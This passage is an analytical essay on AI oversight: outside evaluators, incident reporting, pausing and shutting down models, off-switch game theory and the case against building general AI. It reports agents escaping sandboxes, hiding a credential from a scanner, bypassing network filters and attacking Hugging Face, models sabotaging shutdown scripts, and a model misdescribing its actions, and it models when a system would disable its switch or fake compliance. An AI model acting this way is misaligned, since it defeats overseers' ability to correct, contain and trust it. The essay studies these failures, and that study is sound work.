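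This still falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. That would matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack, because people made the 27 June decision and their reasons may survive only in messages and memories. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but concluded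 that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

Companies also choose their own inspectors, which experts object to in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, and it compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Unlike an AI company, however, a bank does not choose its inspectors and cannot end their access.

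An evaluator without a financial stake still needs the company to invite it back. METR writes that it relies on good relationships with developers, and that concern about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in the future affected its judgement calls while drafting the Hugging Face report. It stands by the report's conclusions. The right to dispute redactions publicly helps because readers learn that something is missing. Having a public body choose the evaluators would help more. Amodei wants federal law to provide for embedded evaluators, and Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

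### Reporting incidents

A near miss at one company can warn others only if they hear about it. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's agents used exposed login details to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was linked to the break-in, and it may have worked out what happened only afterwards. Even so, a prompt report could have led Hugging Face to look for similar activity. On 6 July OpenAI did tell the maker of the compromised software about the flaw its agents had exploited, as security researchers routinely do. Developers have no equally established practice for reporting that a model searched for such flaws on its own.

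An event like the 27 June alert might not count as a serious incident under the Californian and European reporting rules, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed. Near misses are valuable because they show which step of the chain failed while the damage is still small, and enough of them could help researchers estimate how often a serious failure would occur.

Disclosure by one company can also prompt others to disclose. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face attack. It also reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If that number is even roughly right, most such incidents received little public attention. Such lawsuits may make companies more careful, but they also give companies a reason not to look too closely for incidents. A duty to report therefore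 works much better alongside a duty to monitor, since a company can't report incidents it never recorded.

A report also needs to explain the cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This could test OpenAI's explanation that rewards during training taught its agents to collaborate through improvised channels. If the explanation is wrong, the behaviour could return in OpenAI's next model even after the company corrects those rewards.

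## Pausing, withdrawing and shutting down AI systems

An alert helps only if someone can stop the system. "Shutdown" can mean stopping a training run, withdrawing a released model, switching off a running system that may resist, or containing one that has copied itself onto computers its developer does not control. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Act | Who can do it | How fast | When it stops being possible |
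|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run | The developer, or a government with the legal power to order it | Minutes, once someone decides | When the run has finished |
| Withdrawing a released model | The developer, or the cloud company that hosts it | Hours, or much longer if customers depend on it | When outsiders have the weights |
| Switching off a running system that may resist | Whoever controls the computers or their power supply | Minutes, if the system cannot interfere with the switch | When the system can disable the switch or run elsewhere |
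| Containing a system that has copied itself | Data-centre owners, network operators and governments, acting together | Days to months | When copies run on machines that nobody can find or reach |

Training software saves a model's weights at regular intervals, so a developer can stop a run and resume it later with little lost work. But staff can keep using the saved weights, so a pause that covers only training does nothing to prevent harm from the model that already exists.

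Withdrawing a hosted model is also quick. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and began withdrawing the update three days later. Customers' reliance on a model is a bigger obstacle. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products. So many users complained that OpenAI restored it to paying users within days. A hospital that had built its work around a model would have a much better reason to object. Developers could make withdrawal easier by keeping an older, safer model ready to take over.

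### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had already paused one model before the attack on Hugging Face. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work unsupervised for very long periods. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, then also posted the results on a public website. In another test, it split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused internal access, turned these failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then restored limited access.

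Even after this experience, OpenAI did not monitor every place where it ran its models, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pauses that came next to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

| What OpenAI paused | Length | Condition for resuming |
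|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models on research computers where they could run code or reach the internet | Varied; some code execution returned fairly quickly | Stronger isolation, checked for each kind of work |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
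| All other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, after an incident on 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October | Confirmation that the security gap was closed, and further attempts to break out |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued in August. OpenAI needed them to learn whether the largest run would be safe. If a developer stops all training and evaluations during a pause, it learns little about how its models behave, but each experiment it allows carries some of the risk that led to the pause.

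OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment it would need to restart the largest run. When it restarted the run ten days after announcing the hold, it said new safety and security requirements were in place and published encouraging test results for Astra. In one set of tests, researchers gave models the hardest hacking tasks and made the surrounding security systems tempting targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

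The September pause came after an agent with no authorised access to the live internet found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically, which left staff confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts applied, staff were about two hours late.

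OpenAI permanently abandoned the affected run, even though its training had already penalised this behaviour. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents broke out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet by using previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's services. Some of these weaknesses had probably survived the August repairs, so the first pause may have been too short.

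OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after fixing the flaws and improving its shutdown systems. Its models no longer have internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported other vulnerabilities they had found in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The pauses exposed serious weaknesses, but OpenAI alone set the conditions for ending them and judged whether it had met those conditions.

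### The shelved model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in the September incident, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

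Mint describes a trade-off behind the decision. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent model is also more likely to push past a restriction. The long-running model had the same problem. Customers will pay for persistence, so developers will probably keep facing this trade-off.

Shelving a model before release is much easier than withdrawing it afterwards, because no customer relies on it yet. OpenAI did not publish a condition for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra later, and it does not appear to have released the model. It has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra.

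### Why a system might avoid being switched off

Stopping a run is straightforward as long as the system does not interfere. But a system that pursues a goal may have a reason to interfere, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. Suppose it scores 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if someone switches it off first, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening. Its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 points if it disables the switch.

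An obvious remedy is to give the system points for being switched off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined this idea in *Corrigibility* (2015), where a "corrigible" system is one that accepts correction. In the example, if being switched off earns 5 points, the system can expect 9 by leaving the switch alone and 10 by disabling it, so it still does better to disable it. If being switched off earns 15, it does best by getting someone to switch it off as soon as possible, perhaps by frightening them. Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives.

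A system with that reward is indifferent to its switch, so it has no reason to repair a broken switch or to build one into a successor. If maintaining the switch would lower its reward by even a hundredth of a point, the system does better to let it break.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines why a system might have an incentive to keep its off switch. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

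Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The robot's choices then have these expected values:

- act at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = +1
- wait for a reliable human: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = +7
- switch itself off: 0

The robot does 6 points better by waiting, because the human will veto the action exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is always the best choice if the human is reliable and the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

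People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, the value of waiting falls to

0.7 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.3 × ε × (−20) = 7 − 13ε

Deferring to the human is still better than acting at once as long as the human errs less than 46 per cent of the time. This limit falls as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a reliable human | Human error rate above which the robot acts at once |
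|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain about what people want gains nothing by waiting for a reliable human, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch. Its incentive to wait therefore disappears when people most need the switch, which is when the robot is confidently wrong about what they want. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent confident, the true probability is still 70 per cent, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot acts at once, for a true expected value of 1, when waiting would have been worth 6.35.

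A fixed error rate is a crude assumption, because people usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the human's decisions depend on the value of the action. If the robot's belief about that value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ measures how quickly this rises as the action becomes more valuable. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human can tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. When Δ is negative, the robot does better by not consulting the human. That can be the right result, for example when the robot is a driverless car and the human is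 a toddler it is taking to nursery.

Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too uncertain will not be useful. In the model, the robot creates the most value when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence justifies. Extra uncertainty reduces this value more when the robot has more actions to choose from, and a capable general system would have a great many.

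Later work has kept the basic result but treated the human differently. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a game with incomplete information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that this made the setting artificial. It models a human with limited rationality who sends the robot a message, and shows that she has no incentive to lie, although she can still be mistaken.

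A deeper difficulty is that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that could find out for itself whether the action was good would get the full 7 points by disabling the switch and deciding alone, more than it would get by relying on a human who errs 5 per cent of the time. The need for human information therefore becomes a weaker reason to accept shutdown as a system gets better at working out what people want.

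In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that agents meeting a few reasonable-looking conditions will often try to stop a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. He proposes training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times, so that they would not give up anything to change when it happens. Whether training can reliably produce such agents is an open question.

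### Experiments on shutdown resistance

Developers do not give language models an explicit table of points, so these results show what a perfectly consistent planner would do. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested real models in a 2025 experiment. It gave each model a series of simple maths problems on a computer where it could run commands. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could find the shutdown script and rewrite it.

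Palisade told the models to allow themselves to be shut down if this happened. In 100 runs each, OpenAI's codex-mini still sabotaged the shutdown script 12 times, o3 did so 7 times and o4-mini once. Without the instruction, o3's total rose to 79. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet always complied with the instruction, but without it they sabotaged the script 9 times and 3 times respectively.

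Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were ambiguous, because Palisade had asked the models both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When they told the models that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, and published the results in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). Some models still resisted, and the highest rate in any test was 97 per cent. Resistance also depended on whether the wording suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction came in the system prompt, even though developers use it for rules that should take precedence.

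These results are better evidence of a strong tendency to finish tasks than of self-preservation. Reinforcement learning rewards models for completing problems, so they may treat a shutdown script as an obstacle. The effect of the wording about survival is harder to explain this way, though the models could also have been imitating stories about AI. A useful test would be to announce a shutdown after the model had finished all its work. If models resist shutdown only to complete their tasks, they should not resist in this case.

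Knowing why a system resists shutdown helps predict when it will do so, but matters less to someone trying to stop it in the middle of a task. In a 2026 follow-up, Palisade had a language model control a robot dog with a physical shutdown button. In some trials the model changed the dog's software so that the button would not work. People could still have picked up the dog or cut its power, so the experiment is better evidence that a model may try to prevent shutdown than that it could succeed.

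Newer models may respect restrictions better. In an OpenAI test that began just after an automatic reviewer had refused to allow an action, Astra never tried to get round the refusal. But Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. A model can evidently obey a direct refusal and still exceed its authority where nobody has stated the limit. Developers should therefore put the off switch out of the model's reach and regularly test that it works.

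### A system that has copied itself

A system that copies its weights to another computer can keep running after its developer switches off the original. How much time people have to prevent this depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about 2.2 hours, slightly less than OpenAI staff took to stop the September run. The agent in that incident had only a very narrow route out and did not try to copy any weights. If outgoing data were limited to one megabit per second, the copying would take about 93 days, which is why Anthropic began restricting outgoing traffic in 2025 to protect its weights.

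The copy would also need a server with roughly eight top-end AI chips just to hold the weights of a model that size in memory. Relatively few places have such servers, and their owners could search them and cut off customers they could not identify. This would work best in the first hours or days, before the system had obtained money, stolen more accounts or found a smaller model that could do some of its work.

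If the system has already spread widely, finding most of the copies is not enough, because any copy investigators miss could start spreading again. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one. On average they will miss ten, and the chance that they find them all is about 0.004 per cent.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation assessed three options governments could use at that stage. All three have uncertain prospects and severe side effects.

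- Nuclear explosions high above the Earth would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. They would also damage power grids, and with them hospitals, water and food supplies. Protected equipment might survive, and another nuclear state could mistake the explosions for an attack.
- Shutting down the global internet would isolate copies from one another. But thousands of independent operators run the internet, whose design lets traffic find a way round failures. A shutdown would also cut off payments, emergency services and the people coordinating the response, while copies already running in data centres would continue.
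- Specialised AI could hunt down the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. The hunters would need to be capable and able to spread, so people could lose control of them too.

The first two options would have little chance of working unless governments used them early, when the evidence of a rogue system would still be weak. A leader who waited for certainty would probably act too late, but acting on a false alarm would cause a disaster for nothing. More limited measures, such as an agreed way for cloud companies to suspend suspicious accounts in many countries at once, would be much easier to justify on uncertain evidence, but they would have to be in place before the emergency.

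### Why nobody can recall published weights

Copies also spread when people publish or leak a model's weights. The weights are an ordinary file, and the model can run from them without contacting its developer. A website can delete its copy, and a court can punish someone who breaks the licence, but neither removes the file from a private computer. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.

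A developer cannot force an update onto those copies either. If researchers find a new jailbreak in a hosted model, the developer can retrain it or add a filter for every user the same day, but people who have downloaded the weights can ignore the update.

A model can also become more dangerous after its weights are published, because better prompting, new tools and further training may draw out abilities that nobody found when the developer tested it. Publishing weights lets outside researchers study the model and makes users less dependent on one company. But the developer has to judge beforehand what the model could do with its refusals removed and several years of better techniques. A developer that hosts the model instead can revisit its decision whenever new evidence appears.

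## The case for not building general AI

Monitoring, pauses and off switches all deal with a system that someone has already built, and each of them can fail. Some people conclude that nobody should build general AI at all, or at least not yet. Their argument has five premises:

1. General AI, or the superintelligence it could lead to, might cause a catastrophe.
2. No known method gives enough confidence that it would not.
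3. People could not correct the mistake afterwards.
4. Other kinds of AI can provide much of the benefit.
5. Not building general AI is a real option.

The argument can still hold if some of its premises are weakened. If safer AI provided only a third of the benefit, refraining from building general AI would mean giving up more, but it could still be right if the danger were large enough. However, if somebody will build general AI whatever anyone else does, the other premises cannot justify a policy of refraining, though they could still justify refusing to take part.

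### Why superintelligence might be fatal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the boldest claim. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Developers train a model's behaviour but do not write its goals, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who like sweet food and invented contraception. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise end up with goals nobody chose. It could kill people without hating them, because it could have other uses for the energy and materials they live on. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could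 Kill Humans* (2026) summarises the book as saying that nothing stops AI at the human level, and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a system they have grown rather than designed.

The comparison with evolution is the part of the argument most open to doubt. No one checked evolution's results and corrected its course, whereas developers test a model repeatedly during training. Models also learn from human writing, so they start with a good grasp of what people value. Unintended goals still seem likely, but goals that leave no room for people are much less certain.

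The case for refraining requires only that the chance of catastrophe be too high to accept, not the near-certainty the book claims. A reader who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong can therefore still accept the first premise. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate.

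Their claim is about superintelligence, though, and the conclusion is about general AI. One way to connect the two is to assume that general AI would improve itself into superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If self-improvement turned out to be slow, people could build general AI and go no further, provided they could resist the temptation to continue.

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that general AI would be dangerous even if its owners could control it. He imagines a country about to build a system that might give it a decisive advantage. Its rivals would see the system as a threat to them if the country controlled it, and to everyone if nobody did. They would therefore have a motive for sabotage or attack, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Aguirre concludes that unless somebody stops the race to build general AI, it will end in a catastrophic war or with AI in control.

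This argument is important because it would hold even if AI could be made completely obedient. But it overstates how inevitable war is. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb. Superintelligence might be different if its first owner could disarm everyone else without fear of retaliation, but nobody knows whether that would be possible.

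### Whether any method gives enough confidence

A model can know what people want without acting on it. Aguirre compares this with psychopaths who understand how they should behave, and can behave that way when it suits them, but do not care. Developers can reward a model for saying and doing the right things, but he thinks they have no method, even in theory, for making it reliably value what people value. Developers can also produce a better model without understanding it better, by using more compute and data, whereas engineers have to learn more about flight to build a better aeroplane.

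Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, draws on the same point in his case for an international prohibition, published in Persuasion in June 2026. He cites Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. He also argues that a solution found by one scientist would not be enough, because another company or country could go ahead without it.

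That second argument raises the standard a safety method has to meet. Suppose a method makes a superintelligence safe 99 per cent of the time, and companies and governments build 50 of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 are safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. This could be too pessimistic, since safe systems might help contain an unsafe one. It could also be far too optimistic, because some builders might not use the method.

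Some evidence suggests that developers are getting better at this. OpenAI's Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems in tests where GPT-5.6 Sol did so more than half the time. Training can clearly change behaviour a great deal. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and good results from a model that people can still switch off give only limited confidence about one that could outwit them. The premise is probably true today, but it could become false, which is a good reason to attach conditions to any prohibition.

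### Whether people could correct the mistake

The argument depends most on the premise that mistakes with superintelligence could not be corrected. People flew aircraft and prescribed drugs long before they could be confident that either was safe, and they learned from the failures. If they could learn about superintelligence this way, the lack of a proven method would be a reason to go slowly and watch closely. It becomes a reason to refrain from building superintelligence only if the first serious failure would leave nobody able to try again.

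Yudkowsky and Soares put this in terms of before and after. Developers can do all their experiments before a system is able to overpower people, but their methods have to work after it is, and they get only one attempt. An invented example shows why experience from before might not help. Suppose a system values fully achieving its own goal at 10 points, working under supervision at 4, and being caught in a failed attempt to take over at 0. If an attempt would succeed with probability *q*, the system expects 10*q* points from trying, so it does better to behave as long as

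10*q* < 4, or *q* < 0.4

The system behaves exactly as one with good goals would at *q* = 0.05, but tries to take over at *q* = 0.6. Its goals have not changed, and nobody could have predicted the attempt from its earlier behaviour.

Current models are not so calculating. OpenAI's agents left plenty of evidence before they broke into Hugging Face, and they had little to gain. This is the best reason to doubt the premise. If badly trained systems keep misbehaving in visible ways while they are still weak, developers will have many chances to find out what goes wrong. But OpenAI staff saw several warning signs and the attack still happened. Developers also train away the misbehaviour they notice, which could leave misbehaviour that is harder to notice.

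The premise is weaker if people lose control gradually. A company that hands more and more decisions to AI could take some of them back, and voters could demand it. Aguirre expects that by then society could no more turn off AI than it can turn off oil companies or the internet. Reversal would then be very damaging, particularly for whoever went first, but not necessarily impossible. The case for not building general AI is therefore much stronger if the danger is a sudden seizure of power than if it is slow dependence.

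### Narrow AI and AI that does not act

Not building general AI would still leave most existing AI in use. Aguirre calls his alternative Tool AI and would allow very capable systems as long as they do not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The blogger natezsharpe adopts the same rule in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* and gives AlphaFold as an example of a system it would allow. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without needing general knowledge or plans of its own. Researchers once needed months or years in a laboratory to work out a protein's shape, and Google DeepMind has released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

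Protein structure prediction suited a narrow system because AlphaFold had a clear target and a large public collection of known structures to learn from. Most scientific problems have neither. The recent results in mathematics came from general models. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes one case, in which a mathematician at Anthropic claimed in November 2026 to have found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, by working with Claude. Nobody had verified the proof when the article appeared. If it holds up, it will be some evidence that generality matters a lot for discovery and full autonomy matters less, since a person was working with the model.

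Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, wants to build AI that is intelligent but not autonomous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" with one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. It would have no goals in the world and would state how uncertain it was. According to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, in 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit whose main project is to develop this kind of system.

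Scientist AI could also act as a guard on systems that do act. Before an agent did anything, the guard would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over all the theories that fit the evidence:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose one theory has a 90 per cent chance of being right and implies a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, while another has a 10 per cent chance and implies a 20 per cent chance of harm. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the guard blocks the action. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would estimate 0.1 per cent and allow it.

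Nobody can list every theory that fits the evidence, so a real system would have to approximate the sum with a neural network. The network might leave out the theory that predicts disaster, or acquire unintended goals during training. Scientist AI is a research programme, and nobody has yet shown that it can match the leading models. It would also fall short of Bengio's own standard, quoted in The Decoder, that new AI systems should be "fundamentally incapable of harming people", including through misuse. A system that truthfully answers any question could tell a terrorist how to make a virus, so it would need refusals and access limits like any other model.

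### The pressure to turn tools into agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that restricting AI to giving advice would not last. A person has to read a tool's answer and act on it, which takes time. A company that removes the person will be faster and cheaper, and its competitors will have to follow. Gwern adds that agents will also be more intelligent, because they can learn by acting. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem, while a tool is limited to what people give it.

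This prediction has held up well. natezsharpe listed large language models such as Claude and GPT-4 among the systems with only two of Aguirre's three properties, describing them as useful but unable to plan and act. By 2026 their successors were working unsupervised for hours, and some were breaking into other companies' computers. Developers had added autonomy because customers would pay for it and it made the models better at difficult tasks.

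Aguirre replies that governments can change which systems are profitable. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems with all three properties, meaning they would have to pay even if they had not been negligent. He would shield safer designs from this liability. Suppose a company can earn 100 from an agent, or 80 from a tool and the employee who uses it. If the agent brings more than 20 in expected liability, the company will prefer the tool. This could work well for ordinary accidents, but it would work badly for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and perhaps nobody would be left to sue it. Aguirre therefore combines liability with hard caps on compute.

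Gwern's argument is therefore strong against relying on companies to stick to tools voluntarily. It is weaker against an enforced rule, since many profitable things are illegal. But it means that tools are an alternative to general AI only if somebody can prevent people from turning them into agents, so the premise about benefits partly depends on whether it is feasible to refrain from building general AI.

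### Whether not building it is a real option

Countries have given up dangerous technologies before. Examples from natezsharpe include biological weapons, nuclear weapons in orbit and human cloning. Scientists also voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules for such work.

These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever they can, but they are weak evidence about general AI. Hardly anyone stood to make money from biological weapons, and armies had more effective weapons. The Soviet Union still ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty against them. When nuclear tests in the atmosphere were banned, testing moved underground. As natezsharpe acknowledges, general AI promises far greater commercial and military rewards, and the same chips and algorithms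 also have harmless uses. Most of these agreements also date from 1963 to 1975, when the superpowers may have been unusually willing to cooperate.

Miotti relies on a physical difference instead. Training the most advanced AI requires chips from a narrow supply chain and data centres that satellites can see and that use as much power as a small city. He warns that this advantage is temporary, because better algorithms and hardware could let much smaller groups build superintelligence. If he is right, refraining is easier now than it will be later. The hardest part of the case is whether rival governments would agree to refrain.

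In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams. He also wrote that it "is arriving", and he did not announce that Meta would stop developing it. His remarks still matter because the belief that superintelligence is inevitable can help bring it about. A company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to continue too, and its rivals can reason the same way.

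### Never, not yet, or not by us

People who accept the five premises can still disagree about what follows. Some say nobody should ever build general AI, some say nobody should build it until certain conditions are met, and others say only that they will not build it themselves.

The claim that general AI should never be built needs an extra premise, because a method that is missing today may exist in fifty years. The premise might be that no method could ever be good enough, or that people should not create their successors even if those successors would treat them kindly. Aguirre comes close to the second premise when he writes that the future would then belong to AI, but his proposal leaves humanity free to build such systems later. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to present methods. A permanent ban, such as the one Senator Sanders proposed for superintelligence, goes further than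 either position.

The most common conclusion is "not yet." In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include Bengio and Hinton. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* also lists Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

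Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of that month (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and in June 2026 the institute's list of open letters gave a total of 134,015. The counter on the statement's own page still showed 71,390 in July, but it was probably out of date, because the campaign group PauseAI had reported more than 110,000 in March. Signing takes a minute, so the number of signatures matters less than the range of people who agreed on one sentence.

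The signatories may not agree on what the statement means. The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed but said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That covers the condition of scientific consensus but not the condition of public support, since the public could reject a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, read the statement as ruling out actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under anything like present conditions. He thought a reasonable version would hardly affect AI development for the next few years. Neither condition has a numerical threshold. If a tenth of experts could block a consensus, the prohibition might in practice be permanent.

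The statement also does not cover general AI, unless building it would itself bring about superintelligence, so someone can sign it and still want to build general AI next year. Not everyone who wants to slow AI development wants a prohibition. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) contrasts the statement with a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed by 6 October 2026. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing progress, but did not ask for a prohibition.

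Slowing AI development could give safety researchers the time they need. If they could solve the problem in ten years and superintelligence would otherwise arrive in five, halving the pace of progress would give them just enough time. Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", which is too strong unless safety research is hopeless. But nobody knows how long the research will take, so any chosen pace might still be too fast. A prohibition with conditions avoids having to guess, since it ends when the research is done.

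A person can support a later prohibition without wanting an immediate halt. For example, natezsharpe thinks a pause on all leading AI development is neither feasible nor quite justified yet, but wants governments to agree now on the warning signs that should trigger a pause.

The "not by us" position requires the least from other people. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". His decision did not depend on anyone else stopping. It probably did little to slow Anthropic, which can hire a replacement, but his warning reached legislators who would never have read a safety report. Those who stay often argue that it is better for a careful developer to lead than a careless one. This is an objection to resigning as Coxon did, but not to the prohibition proposed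 in the Statement on Superintelligence, because a prohibition would stop the careless developer too.

### Consent and what the public wants

A few companies are risking everyone's lives, and most people had no say in it. Aguirre made this argument when the statement came out, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, saying that the developers had not asked humanity whether it agreed. The complaint is stronger because the companies' leaders have warned of the danger themselves, so they cannot claim to have been unaware of it.

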